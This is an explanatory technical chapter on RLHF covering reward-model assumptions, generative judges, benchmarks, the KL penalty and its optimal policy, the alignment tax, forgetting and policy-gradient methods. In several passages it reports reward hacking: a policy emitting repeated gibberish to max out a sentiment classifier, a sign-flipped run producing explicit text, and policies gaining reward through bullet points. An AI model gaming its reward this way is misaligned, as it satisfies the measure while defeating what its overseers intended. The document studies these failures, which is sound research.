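$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

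So $t$ can only be one half. But a group of raters can produce a cycle even when each rater is consistent. If three raters rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The best a reward model can do is give all three responses the same score.

Even when preferences contain no cycle, assigning each response a single score may not fit them. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), scores can fit the preferences if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each score gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and 88% must prefer A to C. If only 75% do, the majority preferences still rank A above B and B above C, but no set of scores reproduces all three percentages.

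How often cycles occur in human preferences is uncertain. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested language models as judges of long answers and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, so some of these cycles are probably random error. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) found that removing cycles from the data improved results on several tasks, which supports that reading. Other cycles may be systematic. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* attributes them to raters who weigh different qualities in different comparisons, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains a model's apparent cycles as a mixture of several consistent rankings.

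The assumption about noise is probably the most troublesome, because it can fail in ways the data don't reveal. Bradley–Terry assumes that raters' agreement depends only on the score gap, but agreement also depends on how easy a difference is to see. Suppose 95% of raters reject a response with a spelling mistake, but only 60% reject one with a serious legal error because the rest miss it. The model learns a gap of 2.9 for the spelling mistake and 0.4 for the legal error. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that uneven attention can even reverse the ranking that careful raters would give. Choices based on a habit, such as favoring familiar formats, can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so a good fit does not show that the scores measure quality.

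Raters' inconsistency is also partly systematic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that the inconsistency tended in particular directions in two datasets. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, far more than should have changed if their errors had been balanced noise.

Despite these objections, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) kept Bradley–Terry as an approximation for its family of scalar reward models and focused on the data instead. People and language models checked the comparisons together, and its developers corrected or down-weighted labels that conflicted with a trusted reward model. Labels from this process agreed with a human check 93% of the time on objective questions, compared with 81% for labels from people alone.

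### Scoring pairs instead of single responses

One alternative gives up the single score. The General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), represents each response as a vector and computes a score for each pair of vectors. In two dimensions the pair score is

$$s(y, y') = v_1(y)\,v_2(y') - v_2(y)\,v_1(y'),$$

which changes sign when the two responses change places. Picture three responses as arrows of length 1, pointing 120 degrees apart. Each has a pair score of 0.87 against the next, so each beats the next with probability $\sigma(0.87) = 0.70$, all the way around the circle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on this model. It is also cheaper than a network that reads two responses together, which would need 120 runs to compare 16 responses in every pairing. The vector model needs only 16.

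The added flexibility complicates policy training, because no response is best if the preferences form a cycle. The policy then needs a different goal, such as beating the responses of a rival policy. It is unclear how much real preference data needs this flexibility. The researchers built their test data for cycles by switching criteria between comparisons, such as judging one pair on honesty and the next on helpfulness. The test therefore shows that the model can represent cycles, but not that people often produce them.

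### Reasoning before the verdict

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary output layer. It reads a prompt and two responses, writes an assessment, and ends with a token indicating which response it chose. Writing the assessment first lets the model check a calculation or a factual claim before choosing, whereas a scalar model must produce its score in one pass.

*CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the reasoning helps. Its 14-billion-parameter model first gives a one-token verdict, then may write a reflection and give a second verdict. The table shows the model's accuracy on three test sets that cover chat, safety, mathematics and code, alongside that of the strongest scalar model in the paper's comparison.

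| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL, immediate verdict | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% |
| CAMEL, reflection only when unsure | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% |
| CAMEL, reflection every time | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scalar) | 95.1% | 73.8% | 70.2% |

Reflection helped most on RM-Bench, where the differences between responses are subtle and their style can mislead. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because the reinforcement learning rewarded only the second verdict and did not train the first one directly. Reasoning also takes a lot of computation. A comparable 32-billion-parameter model wrote about 900 to 1,100 tokens for each comparison. Zhu and colleagues reduced this computation by skipping the reflection when confidence in the first verdict was high, which preserved most of the gain.

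A generative model's written assessment may not be the real basis for its verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. The model correctly preferred the sympathetic response to the clinical one, but its assessment cited the bulleted list as the reason. A right verdict for a wrong reason still causes trouble in reinforcement learning, because the policy can then earn rewards by adding bullet points.

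Rewarding a judge only for its overall verdict can make it less accurate on the separate criteria. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that compares two responses on several criteria and then gives an overall verdict. When they rewarded only the overall verdict, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but accuracy on the criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. They then added a second model that judged one criterion at a time without seeing the overall verdict, rewarded the judge for agreeing with this second model, and used reference examples to guide the choice of criteria. Overall accuracy rose to 76.7% and accuracy on the criteria to 65.8%.

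### Where reward models stand

RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues, is a set of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which came from real users and were previously unreleased. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. A separate category covers prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct color above every wrong answer, without strongly favoring red over green.

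The best result in the paper was 84.1%, from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model that gives a single score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model prompted to act as a judge, reached 79.5%, but it did much better than the Skywork model in mathematics, with 89.8% against 77.6%. The hardest category was following exact instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", on which the Skywork model scored 66.3%.

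Newer general models score higher, but on an easier version of the test. Lai and colleagues split each set of four responses into three pairs, which raises the expected score from random guessing to 50%. GPT-5 scored 93.4% on these pairs. If its errors were independent, that would correspond to about 81% on the original sets of four.

Scalar and generative models showed the same relative strengths in work from 2026. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), scalar models led overall, but most reached only about 70% on mathematical reasoning, where generative models did better. Chen and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter generative model beat a 27-billion-parameter scalar model on RM-Bench by 75.7% to 67.3% but lost to it on RewardBench by 87.2% to 93.8%. Neither they nor Zhu and colleagues included Skywork-Reward-V2 in their main comparisons, so their results do not show that generative models have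 overtaken the best scalar ones.

### Whether accuracy predicts a better policy

A reward model benchmark is useful to developers if a higher score predicts a better language model after training. Higher scores do predict better responses in best-of-n sampling, where the reward model only picks the best of several finished responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt, and the correlation between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87.

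The link is much weaker for reinforcement learning. The same researchers used PPO to train a policy against each of 17 reward models. Very weak reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about equal quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. These had been built from a different version of the underlying language model than the policy, or trained on different prompts from those used in PPO.

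Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found a similarly weak link with 13 reward models and four small policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Accuracy correlated with the true improvement at less than 0.4, and in some cases negatively. ("True" quality here meant the score of another reward model held out of training, a common substitute for human judgment.)

Part of the explanation is that accuracy counts every misranking equally, while a misranking's effect on training depends on the policy. An error about a response that the policy almost never writes has little effect, and some errors even help. Suppose that an excellent response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and that the policy writes the mediocre response 10% of the time and the excellent one 0.1% of the time. Training pushes the policy toward each response in proportion to the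 response's probability times how far its reward exceeds the average, so the push toward the mediocre response is initially about 90 times as strong. The policy can then get stuck on the mediocre response for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scored that response at −1 would instead steer the policy directly toward the excellent one.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model that scores good responses at 0.51 and bad ones at 0.50 ranks every pair correctly but gives the policy very little to learn from. Shang and colleagues tested a version of accuracy that doesn't count misrankings as errors when the rejected responses score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the results better than plain accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

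For generative reward models, the soundness of the stated reasons may be a better guide to how well the model will train a policy than the accuracy of the verdicts. Lai and colleagues trained the same policy with two judges whose accuracies differed by less than one point on three benchmarks. One policy kept improving, while the other collapsed even as its reward rose. On one benchmark, the judge used to train the policy that collapsed gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the other judge. In another of their experiments, training an 8-billion-parameter judge only on its verdicts raised its accuracy on the paired version of RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy it trained became slightly worse.

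Across the judges tested, plain accuracy correlated with policy quality at 0.22 to 0.38, while a score that also required sound reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The second result rests on only a handful of judges, and a single language model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and graded the judges against them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, also reports that its scores are more closely linked to policy quality than those of earlier benchmarks, for both best-of-n and PPO.

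Malik and colleagues recommend copying the highest-scoring reward model's training recipe to build a new reward model from the same language model as the policy, rather than simply downloading the existing one.

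## The penalty for drifting from the starting model

A reward model is less reliable on text unlike what raters compared, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward any odd string that happens to score well. The standard safeguard subtracts a penalty from each score, so that the policy trains on

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Training maximizes the expected value of $R$, which is the objective from the first section because the log ratio averages out to the KL divergence. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02. With this setting, making a response 1,000 times as probable as it was under the reference model subtracts about 0.14 points from its score, a gap that corresponds to a 53–47 split among raters.

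### What the penalty is for

Ziegler and colleagues tried training without the penalty. The policy continued passages from novels, and its reward came from a classifier that recognizes positive product reviews. It learned to continue quite different passages with the same string, "!! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such text an average probability of 99.97% of being positive.

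The researchers gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. It also preserves variety, since a policy that always writes one response is usually far from the reference model. Finally, the penalty was part of the task, because raters judged only how positive or descriptive a continuation was, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues later gave the first two reasons for their summarization models.

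The penalty helps because it pulls the policy toward a model that already writes well. Encouraging variety alone is not enough, since when Ziegler and colleagues replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, the policy wrote more varied gibberish.

The penalty keeps text fluent whether or not the reward is sensible. During the same project, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward but still left the policy penalized for drifting from natural language. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only fluent, sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

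### Charging it token by token

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the penalty splits the same way. Each token $y_t$ receives the reward

$$-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})},$$

and the last token receives the reward model's score as well. Here is a three-token response with a score of 1.5 and $\beta = 0.1$:

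| Token | Probability under the policy | Probability under the reference model | Penalty term | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.069 | 0 | −0.069 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.005 | 1.5 | 1.505 |

The total is 1.436. The third token's penalty is slightly negative because the policy assigns it a lower probability than the reference model does. The total cannot be negative on average, because the KL divergence is never negative. Unlike the reward model's score, this part of the reward is computed at every token, so it shows where a response departs from the reference model, though not whether the departure is an improvement.

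### Adjusting β to hold a target

A fixed $\beta$ sets the price of drifting but not the amount. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made the resulting models hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a simple controller adjust $\beta$ after each batch:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e), \qquad e = \text{clip}\left(\frac{D_{\text{KL}} - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right).$$

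The clip function replaces any value outside the stated limits with the nearest limit. Suppose the target is 10 nats. If the policy has drifted 9 nats, the error is −0.1 and $\beta$ falls by 1%. If it has drifted 15 nats, the error of 0.5 is cut to 0.2 and $\beta$ rises by 2%, the largest change the controller allows. Doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 adjustments, which prevents one noisy batch from destabilizing the run.

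The team used targets of 10 nats for positive continuations and 6 nats for descriptive ones. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so 10 nats means a typical token was about 1.5 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. For summaries, they went back to a fixed penalty coefficient, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

### The best possible policy

The penalized objective has an exact solution. Take one prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation. Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the objective becomes

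$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator on the right is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not add up to 1. Dividing it by its sum $Z$ makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

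Substituting $\pi^*$ turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, in which each response's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times the exponential of its score divided by $\beta$.

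Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with scores of 0, 1 and 2. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, multiplying each probability by $e^{\text{score}}$ gives 0.5, $0.3e \approx 0.82$ and $0.2e^2 \approx 1.48$, which add up to 2.79. Dividing by that sum gives new probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected score | KL divergence (nats) |
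|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Best policy, $\beta = 5$ | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Best policy, $\beta = 1$ | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Best policy, $\beta = 0.2$ | under 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 1.55 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

At $\beta = 1$, the best policy scores 1.35 − 0.32 = 1.03 after the penalty. A policy that always outputs C would score 2 − 1.61 = 0.39, less than the starting model's 0.70.

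The formula also connects $\beta$ to the raters' preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the exponential of a score gap equals the odds that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and 73% of raters prefer the first, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ favors it by the same 73 to 27. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the odds would be $e^{50}$ to one, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$ to one. The penalty therefore allowed a modest majority preference to become a near certainty, though the actual policy probably stayed well short of that because training ended after 256,000 responses. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly observes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping early at a chosen divergence.

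Nobody can compute $Z$ for real responses because the sum runs over every possible text, so developers still have to train the policy. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for their review classifier by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. After training on 2 million continuations, their policy was still well short of the estimated optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap.

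Reweighting samples can also stand in for training. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the model frozen and subtract a weighted safety cost from the reward. They use the formula to set the weight from a small sample of prompts. Choosing the best of several responses by this combined score came close to methods that retrain the model. (Direct preference optimization, a later training method, also starts from this formula.)

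### The formula as an update of beliefs

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the solution as an application of Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in light of evidence. The reference model is the prior belief, the factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the revised belief.

The derivation starts from scores that are never positive, so that $e^{r}$ lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability of accepting a response. Subtracting 2 from every score in the example leaves the best policy unchanged and gives scores of −2, −1 and 0, so the acceptance probabilities are 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Out of 1,000 responses from the reference model, 500 are A, 300 are B and 200 are C, and the filter keeps about 68, 110 and 200 of them. Their shares of the accepted responses are 18%, 29% and 53%, which match the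 best policy's probabilities under the original scores. The best policy therefore has the same distribution as the reference model's responses that pass the filter.

On this reading, $\beta$ sets the weight of the evidence. Setting $\beta$ to 0.2 is equivalent to passing each response through the same filter five times, while setting it very large is close to ignoring the filter. Setting $\beta$ to zero means treating the reward model as infallible. The prior then determines only which responses are possible, and the optimal policy produces only the highest-scoring of these, or chooses among several if they tie.

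Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they stress that a better reward model would not prevent it. Even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal policy without a penalty would answer every request for a poem about autumn with the same poem. They concede that a user may want only the single best translation or summary, but argue that a full spread of probabilities is still useful as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

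They also question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework at all. Reward maximization without a divergence term has degraded text in translation, storytelling and other tasks. Generative distributional control, which minimizes a divergence from a target distribution without maximizing a reward, produces results comparable to those of penalized reinforcement learning. They conclude that the benefit comes from the divergence. Their account describes the optimum of training well, but it is a less reliable guide to the final model because real runs can end far from that optimum.

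Bai and colleagues found that the expected score rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, and noted that their account did not explain why. The formula does give this relation in the simple case where the reference model's scores follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of those scores is $s$, the best policy's expected score exceeds the reference model's by exactly $s\sqrt{2 D_{\text{KL}}}$.

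### The alignment tax and pre-training updates

Despite the penalty, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks after reinforcement learning, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They worried that a high tax would tempt developers to use the more capable but unaligned model.

To reduce it, they mixed ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage. The combined objective is

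$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pre-training text}}\left[\log \pi(z)\right],$$

with $\lambda = 27.8$. For each small batch, the program computed one gradient from the scored responses and one from passages of GPT-3's pre-training data, and added them. It used eight passages for every scored response. The researchers call the result PPO-ptx, and in their paper the name InstructGPT normally refers to models trained this way.

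The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models when each prompt included worked examples.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | answering questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | counting and comparing facts in a passage | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | choosing the most sensible continuation | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
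| WMT 2015 | translating French into English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Mixing recovered most of the losses, and on HellaSwag PPO-ptx scored higher than GPT-3. The recovery was less complete when the prompt contained no worked examples. PPO-ptx then scored 59.9 on SQuADv2, compared with 64.3 for GPT-3, and 15.2 on DROP, compared with 27.5.

Increasing $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its starting point and seems simpler than adding pre-training text, but it restored benchmark scores less well. Ouyang and colleagues tested larger values of $\beta$ on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with GPT-3 itself as the reference model. Even at $\beta = 2$, 100 times the usual value, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A weight of 20 or more on the pre-training text restored both scores and reduced the reward only slightly. This is probably because the penalty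 compares the two models only on responses to customers' prompts, which seldom resembled a reading test. Pre-training text covers a far wider range, so it also preserves abilities that the prompts never require.

Mixing in pre-training text lowered truthfulness on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was truthful 55% of the time after plain PPO but only 30% after PPO-ptx, about the same as GPT-3. At 175 billion parameters the drop was smaller, from 76% to 71%. The penalty was still needed with pre-training text in the mix, since human ratings were poor with $\beta$ at 0 or 2 and best at about 0.01 to 0.02.

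### Forgetting in later experiments

Neural networks can lose old abilities while learning new ones, a long-standing problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Two studies from 2025 found that post-training with reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning does.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They ran dozens of configurations of each method to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model only for success, with no KL penalty, and hardly changed its scores on unrelated benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning lowered those scores, most steeply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss.

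*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested whether the penalty was responsible. The models forgot roughly as much with the penalty ($\beta = 0.05$) as without it ($\beta = 0$), except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

Both teams credit on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model itself, for the lower forgetting under reinforcement learning. A demonstration may be text that the model would almost never write, and raising its probability lowers the probability of other text. Reinforcement learning instead shifts probability among responses the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation on a small image classifier trained to sort digits into even and odd. They worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's existing predictions,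 and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The training data therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm. Chen and colleagues found a practical way to apply this to language models. Fine-tuning on responses sampled afresh at the start of each epoch greatly reduced forgetting, but sampling only once from the starting model was not enough.

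The result surprised researchers because reinforcement learning minimizes $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, as the derivation above showed, while supervised fine-tuning minimizes the reverse, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$. The first carries little penalty for ignoring part of the target, so they expected reinforcement learning to lose old abilities more readily. Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves. When the policy was a single curve that had to move from old knowledge to a new task, reinforcement learning did forget slightly more than supervised fine-tuning. When the policy had a separate curve for each, reinforcement learning moved the curve for the new task and left the one for old knowledge almost unchanged. A language model with many distinct abilities is arguably closer to the second case.

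InstructGPT does not fit this pattern well. Its SFT model kept more of GPT-3's ability than plain PPO on three of the four benchmarks in the table, despite 16 passes through the demonstrations. The source of the reward may explain the difference. Both 2025 studies rewarded answers that a program could check, whereas InstructGPT's policy was trained to maximize a learned score that could favor a chatty style over the terse answers required by reading tests. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that divergence from the starting model on the new task predicts forgetting, accounting for 71% of the variation in forgetting among their language models. InstructGPT's experiment with a larger $\beta$ suggests that this rule is less reliable when the new task is a broad mix of customers' requests.

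Whether to keep the penalty therefore depends on the reward. A correct answer stays correct however far the policy has moved, so a checkable reward doesn't need the penalty to keep the policy within a reward model's range. The 2025 results also suggest that on-policy training limits forgetting without the penalty. With a learned reward, the policy can still move outside the range where the reward model is reliable, and Chittepu and colleagues present the penalized objective as the standard one for RLHF in 2026.

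## The policy gradient: learning from a score on sampled text

The reinforcement learning stage must adjust billions of parameters so that the policy's responses score higher. Supervised fine-tuning determines its adjustments by computing the gradient of the loss, which lists how much the loss changes with a small change in each parameter. The training program can compute this gradient because the loss is a smooth function of the token probabilities.

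A score on sampled text has no such slope. The program writes a response by drawing tokens at random. If an update raises the probability of "yes" from 0.50 to 0.51, the program will usually draw the same word as before, and the score will not change. Occasionally it will draw a different word, and the score will jump. Policy gradient methods instead use the expected score, which changes smoothly with the probabilities.

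### From a score to a gradient

Let $\nabla$ stand for the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The expected score for a prompt is a sum over all possible responses, in which only the probabilities depend on those parameters:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] = \sum_y r(x, y)\, \nabla \pi(y \mid x).$$

Nobody can add up this sum, and it is not an average that samples could estimate. But the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so $\nabla \pi$ can be replaced by $\pi\, \nabla \log \pi$:

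$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

Each term now includes the probability of its response, so the sum is an average over the policy's own responses. The program can sample one response, score it, and multiply the score by the gradient of the response's log-probability. This estimate of the gradient is correct on average, though any one sample may be far off. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists this "log-derivative trick" among the foundational tools of the field.

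The policy gradient formula does not require differentiating the score, so the score can be a reward model's output, a person's mark out of ten or the result of an automatic test.

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is too:

$$\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Supervised fine-tuning would follow this gradient if the sampled response were a demonstration, so a policy gradient step is fine-tuning on the model's own response, weighted by the score. A response that scores 2 counts as much as two copies of a demonstration, and a negative score makes the response less probable.

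Every token gets the same weight, including those that had nothing to do with the score. When part of the reward arrives earlier, as the penalty for drifting does, the weights can be slightly more precise if each counts only the rewards from its token onward, because a token cannot affect earlier rewards. In the three-token example from the previous section, the rewards were −0.069, 0 and 1.505, so the first token's gradient is weighted by the total, 1.436, and the second and third by 1.505.

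### REINFORCE

The simplest algorithm of this kind is more than 30 years old. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, called it REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". In the notation used here, with learning rate $\alpha$ and a number $b$ called the baseline, the change to the parameters $\theta$ is

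$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\big(r(x, y) - b\big)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

Williams proved that the average update points along the gradient of the expected reward. Williams also reported that the method was generally very slow even when it succeeded. It was slowest on tasks with a single reward at the end of many steps, because the method spreads credit or blame evenly over all the steps. A reward model's score is also a single reward, given only after the response is finished.

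### Why the average score has to come off

A small example shows the role of $b$. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, each with probability 0.5, and the first scores 101 and the second 100. The policy stores one adjustable number for each response, its logit, and a response's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of both exponentials. Raising the first logit by a small amount $\delta$ changes the first response's log-probability by about $0.5\delta$ and the second's by about $-0.5\delta$.

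| Sampled response | Score | Gradient on the first logit, no baseline | Gradient on the first logit, $b = 100.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 101 | 101 × 0.5 = 50.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Second | 100 | 100 × (−0.5) = −50 | −0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 |
| Average | 100.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both columns have the same average, but without a baseline the gradient estimate from a single sample is about 200 times too large and points the wrong way half the time. The program would need to average about 40,000 samples to reduce the typical error to the size of the gradient itself, while with the baseline one sample is enough. InstructGPT's run sampled only about eight responses per prompt.

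Subtracting a baseline leaves the average unchanged because probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[b\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = b \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla \pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

$$= b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The proof requires that $b$ not depend on the sampled response, but $b$ may differ from prompt to prompt. The penalized reward $R$ contains the policy's own log-probability, so differentiating its expectation produces an extra term, $-\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi]$. This term is zero by the same identity, so the program can treat $R$ as a fixed number when computing the gradient.

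Without a baseline, training can be slower and can also settle on the worse response. When all scores are positive, every sampled response becomes more probable, including bad ones. Williams describes the result as a biased random walk. With two possible responses, the policy drifts toward the better one on average, but an unlucky run of samples can lead it to always give the worse one, after which it never samples the better one again. Any baseline between the two scores prevents this, because every update then favors the better response. Learned rewards are at risk of this problem because comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the scores. Christiano and colleagues gave this as a reason to rescale their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread.

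The average score is the usual baseline, but it does not generally minimize the noise. If the first response in the example had probability 0.9, the average score would be 100.9, and the two possible samples would give gradients of 0.01 and 0.81. A baseline of 100.1 would make both exactly 0.09. Williams notes that this ideal baseline is harder to estimate, and that early simulations with it showed only a slight gain in speed.

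The difference between a response's reward and the score expected for its prompt is called the advantage:

$$A(x, y) = R(x, y) - b(x), \qquad b(x) \approx \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\left[R(x, y')\right].$$

Lambert's textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* describes the main algorithms as differing mostly in how they estimate advantages and how they limit each update. The estimate of $b$ that takes the least computation is a running average of all past rewards, which *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) uses in one version of REINFORCE. This average ignores differences between prompts. If responses to an easy prompt usually score 3, responses to a hard one usually score −1, and the running average is 1, then even a poor answer to the easy prompt gets a positive advantage, and even a good answer to the hard one may get a negative advantage. Averaging the scores of several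 responses to the same prompt avoids this problem, as does training a second network to predict the score, as PPO does.

### Training on translation and summary metrics

Researchers applied REINFORCE to text well before anyone trained a language model on human preferences. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) describes two problems with next-word training. During training, the network always continued a correct sentence, but in use it had to continue its own words, so early mistakes compounded. The loss also scored one word at a time, while researchers judged whole translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation in sequences of up to four words, and whole summaries with ROUGE-2, which counts how many of the reference's word pairs appear. Neither metric has a usable derivative, but REINFORCE doesn't need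 one, so the researchers used the metric itself as the reward.

The method never converged in a reasonable time when training started from random parameters. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{40}$ possible ten-word headlines, and a random policy will practically never produce a good one. A network that had already learned to predict the next word narrowed the choice for each word to about 50 on average, instead of 10,000.

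The researchers therefore began with ordinary next-word training and brought in REINFORCE gradually, a procedure they called MIXER. They first applied REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each sentence, then to twice as many, and eventually to the whole sentence. A linear predictor computed the baseline from the network's internal state. The table compares MIXER with next-word training and with Data as Demonstrator, in which the network continues from some of its own words during training but still uses the next-word loss.

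| Task | Metric | Next-word training | Data as Demonstrator | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing headlines for news articles | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translating German talks into English | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Captioning images | BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

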